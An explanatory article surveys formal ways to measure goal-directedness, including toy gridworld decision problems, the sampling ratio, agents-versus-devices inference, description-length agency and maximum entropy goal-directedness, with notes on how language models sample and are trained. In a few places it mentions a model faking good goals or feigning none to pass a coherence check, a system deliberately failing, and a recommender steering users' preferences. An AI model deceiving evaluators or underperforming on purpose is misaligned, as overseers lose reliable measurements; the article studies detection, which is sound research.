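# Measuring goal-directedness in large language models: from tests on small decision problems to frontier systems

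## What it means to test a policy for goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal rather than habit, reflex or chance. AI safety researchers have tried to quantify it because many arguments about dangerous AI start from a system that competently pursues a goal its makers did not intend. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) call coherent, goal-directed behaviour a key prerequisite for such failures.

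The most exact tests apply to a policy, the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A policy-level test scores the whole rule and assumes nothing about how the system implements it. Researchers built such tests for small decision problems, in which they could list every situation and every choice. People now most want to measure large language models, which differ in almost every respect from the systems in those small problems.

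### A world of four squares

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem defined by a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

A robot stands on a two-by-two grid, with square A at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left and D at the bottom right. The state is the square the robot is on. At each step it can stay, move to the other square in its row, or move to the other square in its column. Every action in this example always succeeds, but on a slippery floor a move might succeed nine times in ten. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each square, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 deterministic policies. A random policy instead gives each action a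 probability, such as an even chance of staying or moving.

A reward function formally represents the robot's goal by assigning a number to each state, transition or outcome. Suppose that every step ending on D earns 1, including a step spent staying there, and that all other steps earn 0. Since an endless run could earn an infinite total, theorists discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps later by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that stays on D collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From B or C, the robot can also earn 10 by stepping onto D immediately. From A, it needs two steps to reach D, so its rewards start one step later and the best total is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

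A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total discounted reward from any starting state. Two of the 81 policies are optimal for this reward. Both step onto D from B and C and stay there, and they differ only in whether they leave A sideways or downwards.

The discount factor γ sets how much the distant future counts. Suppose the robot also receives a second reward of 0.6 for each step it stays on A. With γ = 0.9, staying on A for ever is worth 6 and walking to D is worth 9, so an optimal policy leaves. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.2 and leaving is worth 1, so an optimal policy stays. Someone who watched the robot stay on A could not tell whether it placed no value on D or discounted D's reward too heavily to go there.

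### How a language model chooses its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input, called the context, consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the model has already produced. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

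A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides each score *z* by the temperature *T* before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. At temperatures close to zero, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token. A model's behaviour therefore depends partly on the temperature its operator chooses, and the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs.

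A language model can act through tool calls, in which it writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a computer command. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A coding agent is a language model running in this loop.

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives more probability to each next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces whole answers or sequences of tool calls, a grader scores them (by human ratings, a second model or software tests), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method to produce "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues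 that a language model before reinforcement learning is a dynamical system rather than an optimizer, and that developers have to train it to act as an optimizer.

The score used in training is not necessarily the goal of the finished model. It shapes the policy, which may end up pursuing the score, something that correlated with the score during training, or nothing in particular.

### Capability and coherence

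Capability is what a system can bring about, and it is distinct from goal-directedness. A beginner at chess may try to win but lose for lack of ability. Conversely, Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that a system could in principle know accurately how the world will develop and how to change it, without any of this knowledge affecting what it does. A test that counts only successes can't distinguish the two properties, since a poor result can come from either weak ability or weak pursuit of the goal.

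Coherence here means not acting against oneself. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of incoherence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap for onion and back to mushroom for free. They end up with what they started with, minus a penny. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, because another strategy (here, keeping the original slice) does strictly better.

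A system can avoid every such loss and still have nothing that most people would call a goal. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, since neither seems to have a goal that a trader could set back.

"Coherence" also has a statistical meaning, which is easy to confuse with the one above. Hägele and colleagues asked language models each question at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance, where its answers scatter. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, this share rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, the share fell with size on easy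 questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper took this as a sign that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The inference is weak. RobertM's forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never errs counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered. Consistent errors can also come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. A reply on the paper's behalf accepted some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The measure is useful as a measure of how repeatable a model's mistakes are.

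### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to ascribe goals to a system without looking inside it. On this view, a system has goals to the extent that ascribing them helps to predict what it does. As Xu and Rivera summarise it, there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and an observer can only say how well a description in terms of beliefs and desires fits its behaviour. For example, a person who has never seen a chess program's code can predict many of its moves by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, however, adds nothing to a prediction from gravity.

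This suits measurement because the accuracy of predictions can be quantified. Xu and Rivera describe a 2018 method by Orseau and colleagues that infers from a system's behaviour the probability that it is an "agent" rather than a "device". Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is based on a similar comparison, between predictions that assume a given utility function and predictions that assume random action.

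Observing a system from the outside can miss differences that haven't yet shown up in its behavior, though. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but Grace expects the second to drive off eventually. A policy-level test partly protects against this mistake, because a policy covers what a system would do in every situation and not only what it is doing now, but the protection depends on the tester's access to those other situations.

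### Every policy is optimal for something

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so checking whether such a function exists can't show that a policy is goal-directed. Suppose the robot in the four-square grid circles forever, from A to B to D to C and back to A. If each of those four moves earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, circling is optimal because it earns the maximum at every step. A reward function built the same way makes any of the other 80 policies optimal, and a reward of 0 everywhere makes all 81 optimal at once.

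Shah states the argument for any policy. Let the utility be 1 whenever the system takes the action that the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then maximizes utility perfectly. For the twitching robot, this utility function amounts to a list of which twitch to make at each moment. We therefore learn nothing about a system's behaviour from the fact that it maximizes *some* utility function.

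A useful test has to restrict the rewards or weigh them. Suppose rewards may depend only on the square where a step ends. Circling is then optimal only if all four squares give the same reward, because otherwise the robot would do better to stay on a square with the highest reward. A stricter rule allows a reward on one square only. Each of the four possible target squares has two optimal policies, so 8 of the 81 policies pass, and a policy drawn at random has about a one in ten chance of passing. Weighing forbids no rewards but gives a policy a higher score if it does well under many randomly drawn rewards. The sampling ratio, which compares how likely a policy is under two ways of drawing policies, takes this approach.

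Either way, somebody has to decide which goals count as natural, and they may get it wrong. A night watchman on his rounds walks in circles for a good reason, but he would fail under the one-square rule. Grace makes a similar point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not tricked the traveller, who wanted to be in Paris for a while.

### Whether capable systems must become coherent

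Yudkowsky's argument is often read as showing that every sufficiently capable system must be goal-directed, which would leave little need to measure the property. He argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies behaves as if it assigned consistent values to outcomes and maximized their expected sum. A machine much more intelligent than humans would not visibly waste what it values, so it should at least look coherent to us, though he grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. Shah replies that the coherence theorems behind this argument exclude no behaviour, so intelligence alone does not imply goals, and any reason to expect goals has to come from facts about how people build AI. Grace accepts the logic but thinks it settles less than it seems to, because what matters is which behaviours become more likely. She imagines an assistant that signs its user up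 for a $5 gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then takes $1 off for going only in the evenings, which brings the price to $6. An outsider can invent a preference that fits these choices, but if the assistant actually prefers to save money, it has a reason to change, and Grace expects such changes to make systems less wasteful and so more goal-directed. She concedes that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that humans have stayed incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace was the primary author, adds that the system must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough by it, respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. Shah is right about what the theorems prove, but they do not determine how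 strong the pressure towards coherence is, and that is where he and Grace still differ.

The researchers who first proposed the sampling ratio imagined in 2024 that developers might one day run a "coherence evaluation" throughout a model's training, and stop, or commit in advance to stop, once the score reached a certain level. Their reason was that a test of whether a model has *good* goals can mislead if the model has no stable goals, and by the time it has them it may be able to fake good behaviour. A coherence score would not require anyone to know what the goal was, but it might still be vulnerable to faking, since a model that can fake good goals could perhaps also fake having none. More immediately, the researchers acknowledged that their measure was still too hard to calculate for real AI systems in most environments.

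## Formal theory: which reward functions would a policy serve?

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others. The sampling ratio, G, measures this difference. A tester fixes the states, actions and transitions of a decision problem, leaves the rewards unspecified, and compares different ways of drawing a policy at random. Xu and Rivera define three of these ways.

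- Uniform policy sampling (UPS): the tester picks an action at random for each state, which makes all deterministic policies equally likely.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS): the tester draws every reward independently, with all values between −1 and 1 equally likely, and then takes a policy that is optimal for those rewards.
- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS): the tester does the same, but puts rewards on only a few states or transitions and leaves the rest at or near zero.

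For a policy π₀, the basic version of the ratio is

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | URS) / P(π₀ | UPS).

If there are *n* policies, each has a probability of 1/*n* under UPS, so G is *n* times the probability that a random reward function leads to π₀. G is 1 when a random reward function is as likely to lead to π₀ as picking a policy at random, and 0 when random reward functions almost never lead to it.

For example, a robot lives in a world of two squares, A and B. On each square it can stay or switch to the other, so there are four policies, "go to A and remain", "go to B and remain", "always stay" and "always switch". Each step earns the reward of the square where it ends. Unless the two rewards are equal, the only optimal policy is to go to the square with the higher reward and remain there. Each square has the higher reward in half of all draws, so "go to A and remain" and "go to B and remain" each have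 a probability of 1/2 under URS. Each has a probability of 1/4 under UPS, so each scores 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero, so both score 0.

The top score grows with the size of the world. The robot on the two-by-two grid had 81 policies. If rewards attach to squares and the discount factor is close to 1, the robot walks to the square with the highest reward, and from the opposite corner it passes through the better of the two squares in between. Eight policies fit this description, each with a probability of 1/8, so each scores 81/8, or about 10. The robot that scores 2 in the small world is doing the same thing as the robot that scores 10 in the larger one, so a tester cannot compare raw scores from different environments.

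Xu and Rivera argue that a high score is evidence about the system behind the policy, because a policy that serves many reward functions would need to adapt to new circumstances and would probably have to select actions by their consequences. In the two-square world, however, "Go to A and remain" gets the highest possible score, and a table with two entries is enough to carry it out. G measures the share of reward functions that a policy serves, which depends on both the behaviour and the environment.

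### From a classifier's answer to a score

Even ten states with four actions each allow 4^10 policies, a little over a million, and realistic problems allow far more than anyone could list. Counting how often random rewards lead to one particular policy is hopeless there, partly because a tiny change in a single reward can change which policy is optimal. Xu and Rivera turn the problem round. They flip a fair coin, draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and train a classifier to guess from the policy which way the coin fell. Let *p* be the probability of heads given the policy. By Bayes' theorem,

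p = ½·P(π₀ | URS) / [½·P(π₀ | URS) + ½·P(π₀ | UPS)].

The halves cancel. Dividing the top and bottom by P(π₀ | UPS) leaves

p = G / (G + 1), and therefore G = p / (1 − p).

Suppose the coin is flipped 400 times in the two-square world, giving about 200 heads and 200 tails. The policy "go to A and remain" results from about 100 of the heads and 50 of the tails. Someone who sees that policy should therefore put the chance of heads at 100/150, or 2/3. The odds of heads are then (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, which matches the score.

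The formula assumes equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the training set had twice as many URS policies as policies of the other kind, *p*/(1 − *p*) would equal 2G. The formula also assumes an ideal classifier that receives the whole policy as input. A classifier that receives only a summary, such as the number of states in which the policy stays in place, can at best estimate the ratio for that summary, and it gives the same score to every policy with the same summary.

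Small errors matter a great deal near the top of the scale, where *p* = 0.99 gives a score of 99 and *p* = 0.999 gives 999. Xu and Rivera expect this trouble when the two kinds of policy are easy to tell apart, as USS and UPS policies may be. They suggest splitting the comparison into steps with less distance between them:

P(π₀ | USS) / P(π₀ | UPS) = [P(π₀ | USS) / P(π₀ | URS)] × [P(π₀ | URS) / P(π₀ | UPS)].

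A separate classifier can then estimate each factor.

### Where rewards attach and how far ahead they count

The two-square scores change if rewards depend on transitions instead of squares. There are now four independent rewards: *a* for staying on A, *b* for staying on B, *c* for moving from A to B and *d* for moving back. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward per step matters. The robot can average *a* by staying on A, *b* by staying on B, or (*c* + *d*)/2 by going back and forth forever.

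Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 changes none of the comparisons. Going back and forth is then best when *a* and *b* are both below *m* = (*c* + *d*)/2, which has probability *m*² for a given *m*. The average of *m*² is its variance plus the square of its mean, 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24. "Always switch" therefore has a probability of 7/24 under URS and scores 4 × 7/24 = 7/6. The remaining 17/24 divides equally between the two policies that settle on a square, so each has a probability of 17/48 and a score of 17/12. "Always stay" scores 0, because a robot on the worse square would gain in the long run by moving, however low the reward for the move itself.

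With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. The robot stays on A if *a* is greater than *c* and stays on B if *b* is greater than *d*. These are two independent even chances, so all four policies have a probability of 1/4 and score 1. The scores for other discount factors lie in between:

| Policy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain | 1 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
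| Go to B and remain | 1 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
| Always stay | 1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Always switch | 1 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 |

"Always switch" scores 0 if rewards attach to squares, and anything from 1 to 7/6 if they attach to transitions. The 7/6 assumes that rewards are drawn uniformly, and drawing them from a bell curve would raise it to about 1.22. The higher score under transition rewards is not simply a defect, because going back and forth can serve a goal, as it does for a shuttle bus, just as walking in circles does for the night watchman. But a score of this kind means little until the tester has said what the rewards attach to, how they were drawn and how far ahead they count.

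### Near misses and sparse rewards

No real system is exactly optimal for any interesting goal, so a test that counts only perfect policies would give almost every system a score of 0. Xu and Rivera therefore add a step in which the tester, after drawing the rewards, draws a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. The tester then picks a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best, for example by stopping training early.

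In the two-square world, suppose again that rewards attach to squares and that γ is close to 1. The tester accepts any policy that loses at most 0.2 per step on average from either starting square, and chooses among the acceptable ones with equal probability. "Always stay" loses the full difference between the squares' rewards if the robot starts on the worse square, so it is acceptable only when that difference is 0.2 or less, which happens in 19% of draws. "Always switch" loses half the difference, so it is acceptable in 36% of draws. The scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0 become 1.64 for each of the settling policies, 0.19 for "always stay" and 0.53 for "always switch". A wider tolerance moves all four scores closer to 1, and if the tester accepts every policy, URS and UPS become the same procedure.

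USS addresses the problem of contrived goals. A reward function that rewards a system for whatever it happens to do needs an entry for every state, whereas one for reaching a single place needs only one entry. Xu and Rivera use sparsity, meaning rewards on few states or transitions, as a stand-in for simplicity. In one version, the tester draws a number *k* between 1 and the number of transitions, assigns random rewards to *k* randomly chosen transitions and solves for an optimal policy. In another, *k* is fixed at 1% of the total. They also expect sparse rewards to favour far-sighted policies, since a system has to plan a route to rewards that are in only a few places.

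A reward function can be simple without being sparse. "Every step to the left earns 1" is a simple rule, but it rewards a large share of all transitions. Xu and Rivera themselves suggest that some measure of how far a reward function can be compressed might replace sparsity.

The two-square world also shows an odd effect of penalties. Suppose a single transition carries a reward, positive or negative with equal chance, and one of the optimal policies is chosen uniformly at random. "Always switch" now scores highest against UPS, at 1.5, because a positive reward on either of the two moves makes it the only optimal policy. The settling policies score 1. "Always stay" scores 0.5, which comes entirely from draws where a move carries a penalty and the robot can gain nothing anywhere. If the tester instead compares USS with URS at γ = 0.9, "always stay" scores highest, at about 4.3, because URS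 so rarely produces it. Xu and Rivera describe this last ratio as a measure of how sparse a policy's goals are *given* that it is already coherent to some degree, and the example shows why that condition is needed. The example can't test whether USS favours far-sighted policies in larger worlds, because a world of two squares is too small to require planning a route.

### Do short-sighted policies score low?

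Safety researchers would worry less about a system that only ever pursues the next reward than about one that plans for the distant future, so it matters whether G distinguishes between them. Xu and Rivera offer what they call a loose argument that it does. Suppose a policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in some state. If this is optimal, the reward for that action must be very high, and many other policies that take the same action there will also be optimal from that state. Since the policy is only one of many, its probability under URS must be low, and so must its score.

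The table contradicts this. At γ = 0 every policy in the two-square world is short-sighted in this sense, and each scores 1. The argument leaves out the denominator of G. Many policies share the same action in a given state, but this lowers the probability of each one by the same factor under URS and UPS. The same holds in larger worlds. With ten states, four actions in each and independent rewards on transitions, a robot that looks one step ahead is equally likely to prefer any of the four actions in each state. Every policy then has a probability of about one in a million under both procedures and scores exactly 1. If rewards attach to squares, short-sightedness does not lower the score, because a robot that looks one step ahead in the two-square world still goes to the better square and stays there, and this policy scores 2.

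If the tester draws rewards for a far-sighted robot, policies that only a short-sighted one would choose still get low scores. For example, "always stay" scores 0.12 at γ = 0.9. But the tester decides how far ahead the robot looks by choosing γ. The policy is only a list of actions, and "go to A and remain" is the same list whether the robot looks one step ahead or a thousand.

### Agents and devices

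The test of "agents" against "devices" applies Bayes' theorem in the same way. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, count a system as an agent if an observer can best describe it by a goal, and as a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it better. They average the probability of the observed actions over many possible devices to get M_d, and over many possible goals to get M_g. Giving both kinds an even chance beforehand, they arrive at

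P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

This is the formula for *p* with agents in place of URS and devices in place of UPS. Their agents are also imperfect, each taking one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε.

This test scores a stretch of observed behaviour, whereas G scores a whole policy. Consider the two-square robot again, with two possible goals, being on A and being on B, and with devices that react only to the current square. Ten steps of constant switching favour a device over an agent by 77 to 1. If the robot starts on B, moves to A and stays there for the other nine steps, the test gives it a 65% chance of being an agent. If it starts on A and stays for ten steps, it gets exactly 50%, whether its policy is "go to A and remain" or "always stay". The test can't distinguish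 these policies here because they differ only on B, where the observer never saw the robot, but G separates them completely.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths that they steered through a gridworld with four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted to the kind of cell ahead and to the last move, which allowed 4^24 deterministic rules. The method classified a path that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device's, by odds of more than a hundred million to one, and a straight path to the magenta balloon as an agent's, by more than 900 to one. It also classified a roundabout path to the blue balloon as an agent's, by nearly 100,000 to one, although the path took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. The roundabout path gave higher odds than the straight one because a long path to a place that is hard to reach provides more evidence of a goal. The odds therefore measure how sure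 an observer can be that the system has a goal, not how strongly the system pursues it.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the observer considers. One path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agents with a single fixed goal explained it worse than devices did, but agents that may occasionally change their goal explained it far better. The method also has to choose between the device and agent descriptions even if neither predicts well. For 100 random steps, it gave a 92% chance of a device, although both descriptions predicted the path slightly worse than assuming four equally likely moves at each step.

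To cover more than a handful of goals and rules, Orseau and colleagues consider giving each one a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. A device can then contain a general-purpose planner together with a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner. They also consider counting the time a description takes to run. But their setup doesn't count the agents' planning, so almost anything might come out as an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty on goals to compensate. Xu and Rivera consider this treatment of devices more elegant than their own uniform draw. It discounts a complicated reflex more than a simple one, but somebody has to set the weighting by hand.

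### Counting the bits that serve a goal

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a measure built entirely on the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In the form that Xu and Rivera give, the agency of a policy π is

g(π) = max over (u, M) of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ],

where *u* is a utility function and *M* is a universal computer that supplies the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. The minimum runs over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much *u* as π does, given those beliefs. In words, one looks for a goal that is short to state but that only long programs can achieve as well as π does.

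A policy can't get a high g from a utility function that rewards whatever it does. Such a function contains a copy of the policy, so it takes about as many bits to describe, and the difference is roughly zero. Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans optimally while considering every computable environment, has infinite g because no finite program can match it. In the two-square world, a policy consists of only two yes-or-no choices, so there are very few bits to count.

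Nobody can calculate g, because no program can compute K for every object, the expected utility depends on an uncomputable prior, and the maximum is over all computable utility functions and all universal computers. G can be calculated, but doing so takes a lot of computation.

The measure g may also rank powerful optimizers too low. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader pointed out that such optimizers can be very short programs. A program that searches every possible plan and carries out the one that achieves the most *u* is only a few bits longer than *u* itself, so it might pursue its goal ruthlessly and still score close to zero. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and replied that the version without limits on computing was only a toy model, and that a realistic measure would also count computing time. That change seems necessary, because short programs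 that search are the systems that a test of goal-directedness most needs to detect.

### Checking for contradictions

John Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, looks for contradictions in a policy's choices, whereas the tests so far compare probabilities or lengths. Suppose that only the outcome at some distant time matters. The value of a state at any earlier time is then the value of the best final outcome the system can still reach from it. This must equal the highest value among the states the system can reach in the next step, which is a Bellman equation with no immediate reward. Wentworth checks whether any set of values satisfies this equation and fits the policy's choices.

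Suppose the two-square robot makes a fixed number of moves and only its final square counts. A robot that always stays will end on A if it starts there, although it could have reached B, so A must be worth at least as much as B. If it starts on B, it ends on B, so B must be worth at least as much as A. "Always stay" therefore fails, because it fits only if the two squares are worth the same. "Always switch" fails for the same reason on its last move. The two settling policies pass. For example, "go to A and remain" fits a value of 1 for A and 0 for B. These results match those from G when rewards attach to squares.

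If all final states have the same value, every policy fits, because no choice makes a difference. Wentworth therefore either excludes this trivial case or requires an indifferent system to choose at random. The second option is too strict for the two-square world. With two moves left, a robot on A could step off and come back without losing any value, so it is indifferent between staying and stepping off. The policy "go to A and remain" would fail this requirement because it always stays.

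*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves the general result for deterministic problems. If a policy's choices contradict each other along a chain that links all the final states, the policy is optimal only when those states all have equal value. The converse also holds. The result extends to approximately optimal policies, for which a contradiction means that two values can differ only slightly. However, it requires that the system receive no rewards before the final state. If a tester can reward the system at every step, rewards large enough to outweigh everything that comes later can make any policy optimal. This restriction answers Shah's point that every system maximizes some utility function, because the question becomes whether a system maximizes utility over something specified in advance, such as the final state.

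The check therefore suits long-range goals but misjudges others. A shuttle bus fails it, although "always switch" scores 7/6 when rewards attach to transitions and count far into the future. The check also gives only a yes or a no. The sampling ratio does not reliably reproduce that result in practice, since Xu and Rivera's trained classifiers rated policies about the same after the two researchers altered them to fail the check. The check can find a contradiction only if the system can reach the same choice by more than one path. In an environment where paths branch and never rejoin, each choice between two futures comes up only once, so every policy passes.

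## Formal theory: how well does a goal predict a policy?

A tester can also start from a single goal and measure how well it predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is based on Dennett's intentional stance, and it compares the goal's predictions with a guess that gives every action the same probability.

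The main example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor, with a piece of cheese to the left or right with equal chance. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves towards it or away from it. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps.

1. The tester chooses the decision variables, which are the actions under test, and the target variables, which the supposed goal is about. Here the decision is the mouse's move, and the target is whether it gets the cheese.
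2. The tester assigns a utility to each outcome, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, the tester finds the most random policy that reaches it. In the corridor, this policy goes to the cheese with the same probability on either side.
4. The tester finds which of these policies best predicts the real one, and subtracts the score of the uniform guess.

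Let Π stand for the set of policies from step 3. The score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is then

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(action | observation) − log(1/number of actions) ) ],

where the sum runs over all the decisions and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

The best predictor of the 80% mouse is the policy that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The score rises steeply near perfect success, from 0.37 nats at 90% to 0.64 at 99% and 0.69, or one bit, at 100%. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 because, although its behaviour is completely regular, assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict it.

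### The most random policy that does equally well

A mouse could also reach an 80% success rate by always finding the cheese when it is on the right and only 60% of the time when it is on the left. The goal gives no reason to expect such a difference, so step 3 leaves it out. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain of all the probability distributions that fit what one knows. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a justification from game theory: this choice minimises the expected prediction error if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit. The entropy here measures only the randomness of each choice, given the information available to the system at the time. Including the randomness of the world would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

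For a single decision, the maximally random policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The rationality parameter β corresponds to 1/*T*, where *T* is a language model's sampling temperature. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time is four times as likely to approach it as to leave it, and the two outcomes differ by 2 in utility, so exp(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2.

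When a system makes several decisions in a row, the value of an early one depends on what the system will do later. An algorithm called soft value iteration therefore works backwards from the last decision. The value of taking action *d* in state *s* at step *t* is

Q_t(s, d) = E [ U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, d′)) ],

where *s*′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions *d*′ available there. At the last step, Q is just the expected utility. The policy then chooses *d* with a probability proportional to exp(β Q_t(s, d)). Ordinary planning would value the next state by its best action alone. The log of the sum is a "soft" maximum, to which every action contributes and the better ones contribute more.

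Suppose a mouse chooses between two rooms and then between two doors. Both doors in the left room lead to cheese, but only one in the right room does. If cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of 0, the rooms have equal value under ordinary planning. At β = ln 3, each door with cheese contributes 3 to the sum and the door without it contributes 1, so the total is 6 for the left room and 4 for the right. The soft policy enters the left room 60% of the time because more of its doors lead to cheese.

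A mouse that always gets the cheese in this maze scores only ln(4/3), or 0.29, because three of the four routes lead to it. If only one route did, the mouse would score ln 4, or 1.39. Success at an easy task is little evidence of a goal, and MacDermott and colleagues' gridworld experiments show broadly the same pattern.

To find the best β, the tester compares the expected utility of the real policy with that of the soft policy, and raises β if the real policy's is higher. For the 80% mouse, the real policy's expected utility is 0.6 and a random policy's is 0, so β rises to ln 2, where the soft policy's is also 0.6. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure cannot get stuck on a lower one. For a perfect mouse, β rises without limit, but the score settles at 0.69. Recorded runs can stand in for the real policy, but the tester still has to run the soft policies in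 the environment.

### Properties of the score

Multiplying a utility function by 2 does not change the goal, so it should not change the score. MEG stays the same because β halves to compensate. If β were instead fixed at 1, doubling the utilities from 1 and −1 to 2 and −2 would raise a perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behavior had not changed. For the 80% mouse, the same doubling would lower the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin flip.

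The invariance also holds for negative multiples, which turn a goal into its opposite. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is accidental, and consistent failure is also unlikely to be accidental. They also suggest a version that gives negative scores to policies that do worse than chance. A later measure, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), is also negative for performance below chance. The unsigned version is useful in safety testing because it would register a system that deliberately fails.

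The score ranges from 0, for a uniformly random policy, to a maximum found by taking the log of the number of actions available at each decision and adding these up. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best policy for the goal, or the only worst one. For twenty decisions with two options each, the maximum is 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. Raw scores therefore depend on the size of the problem, as they do with G.

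A system that can't affect a goal always scores 0 for it. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that reaches it is the uniform one, which predicts behaviour no better than a uniform guess. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find this unsatisfactory. They argue that in a maze without cheese, 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so every mouse would be equally directed at the missing cheese. They also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and think the result there may depend on what counts as affecting the utility. But the score is 0 in both cases, since it depends only on whether different policies reach different expected utilities. A score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal, which seems right when nothing the mouse does could affect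 the utility.

A stronger objection is that a measure like MEG does not separate having a goal from being able to reach it. If a mouse craves cheese but cannot tell where it is, every policy finds the cheese half the time, so the mouse scores 0, the same as a mouse with no interest in cheese.

### When nobody knows the goal

A tester often suspects that a system has a goal but can't say which. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. MEG is then the highest score achieved by any utility function in a chosen class, which may include every utility function over the target variables. For the mouse and its cheese, that class reduces to three cases (preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent), because every other utility function is equivalent to one of these after rescaling.

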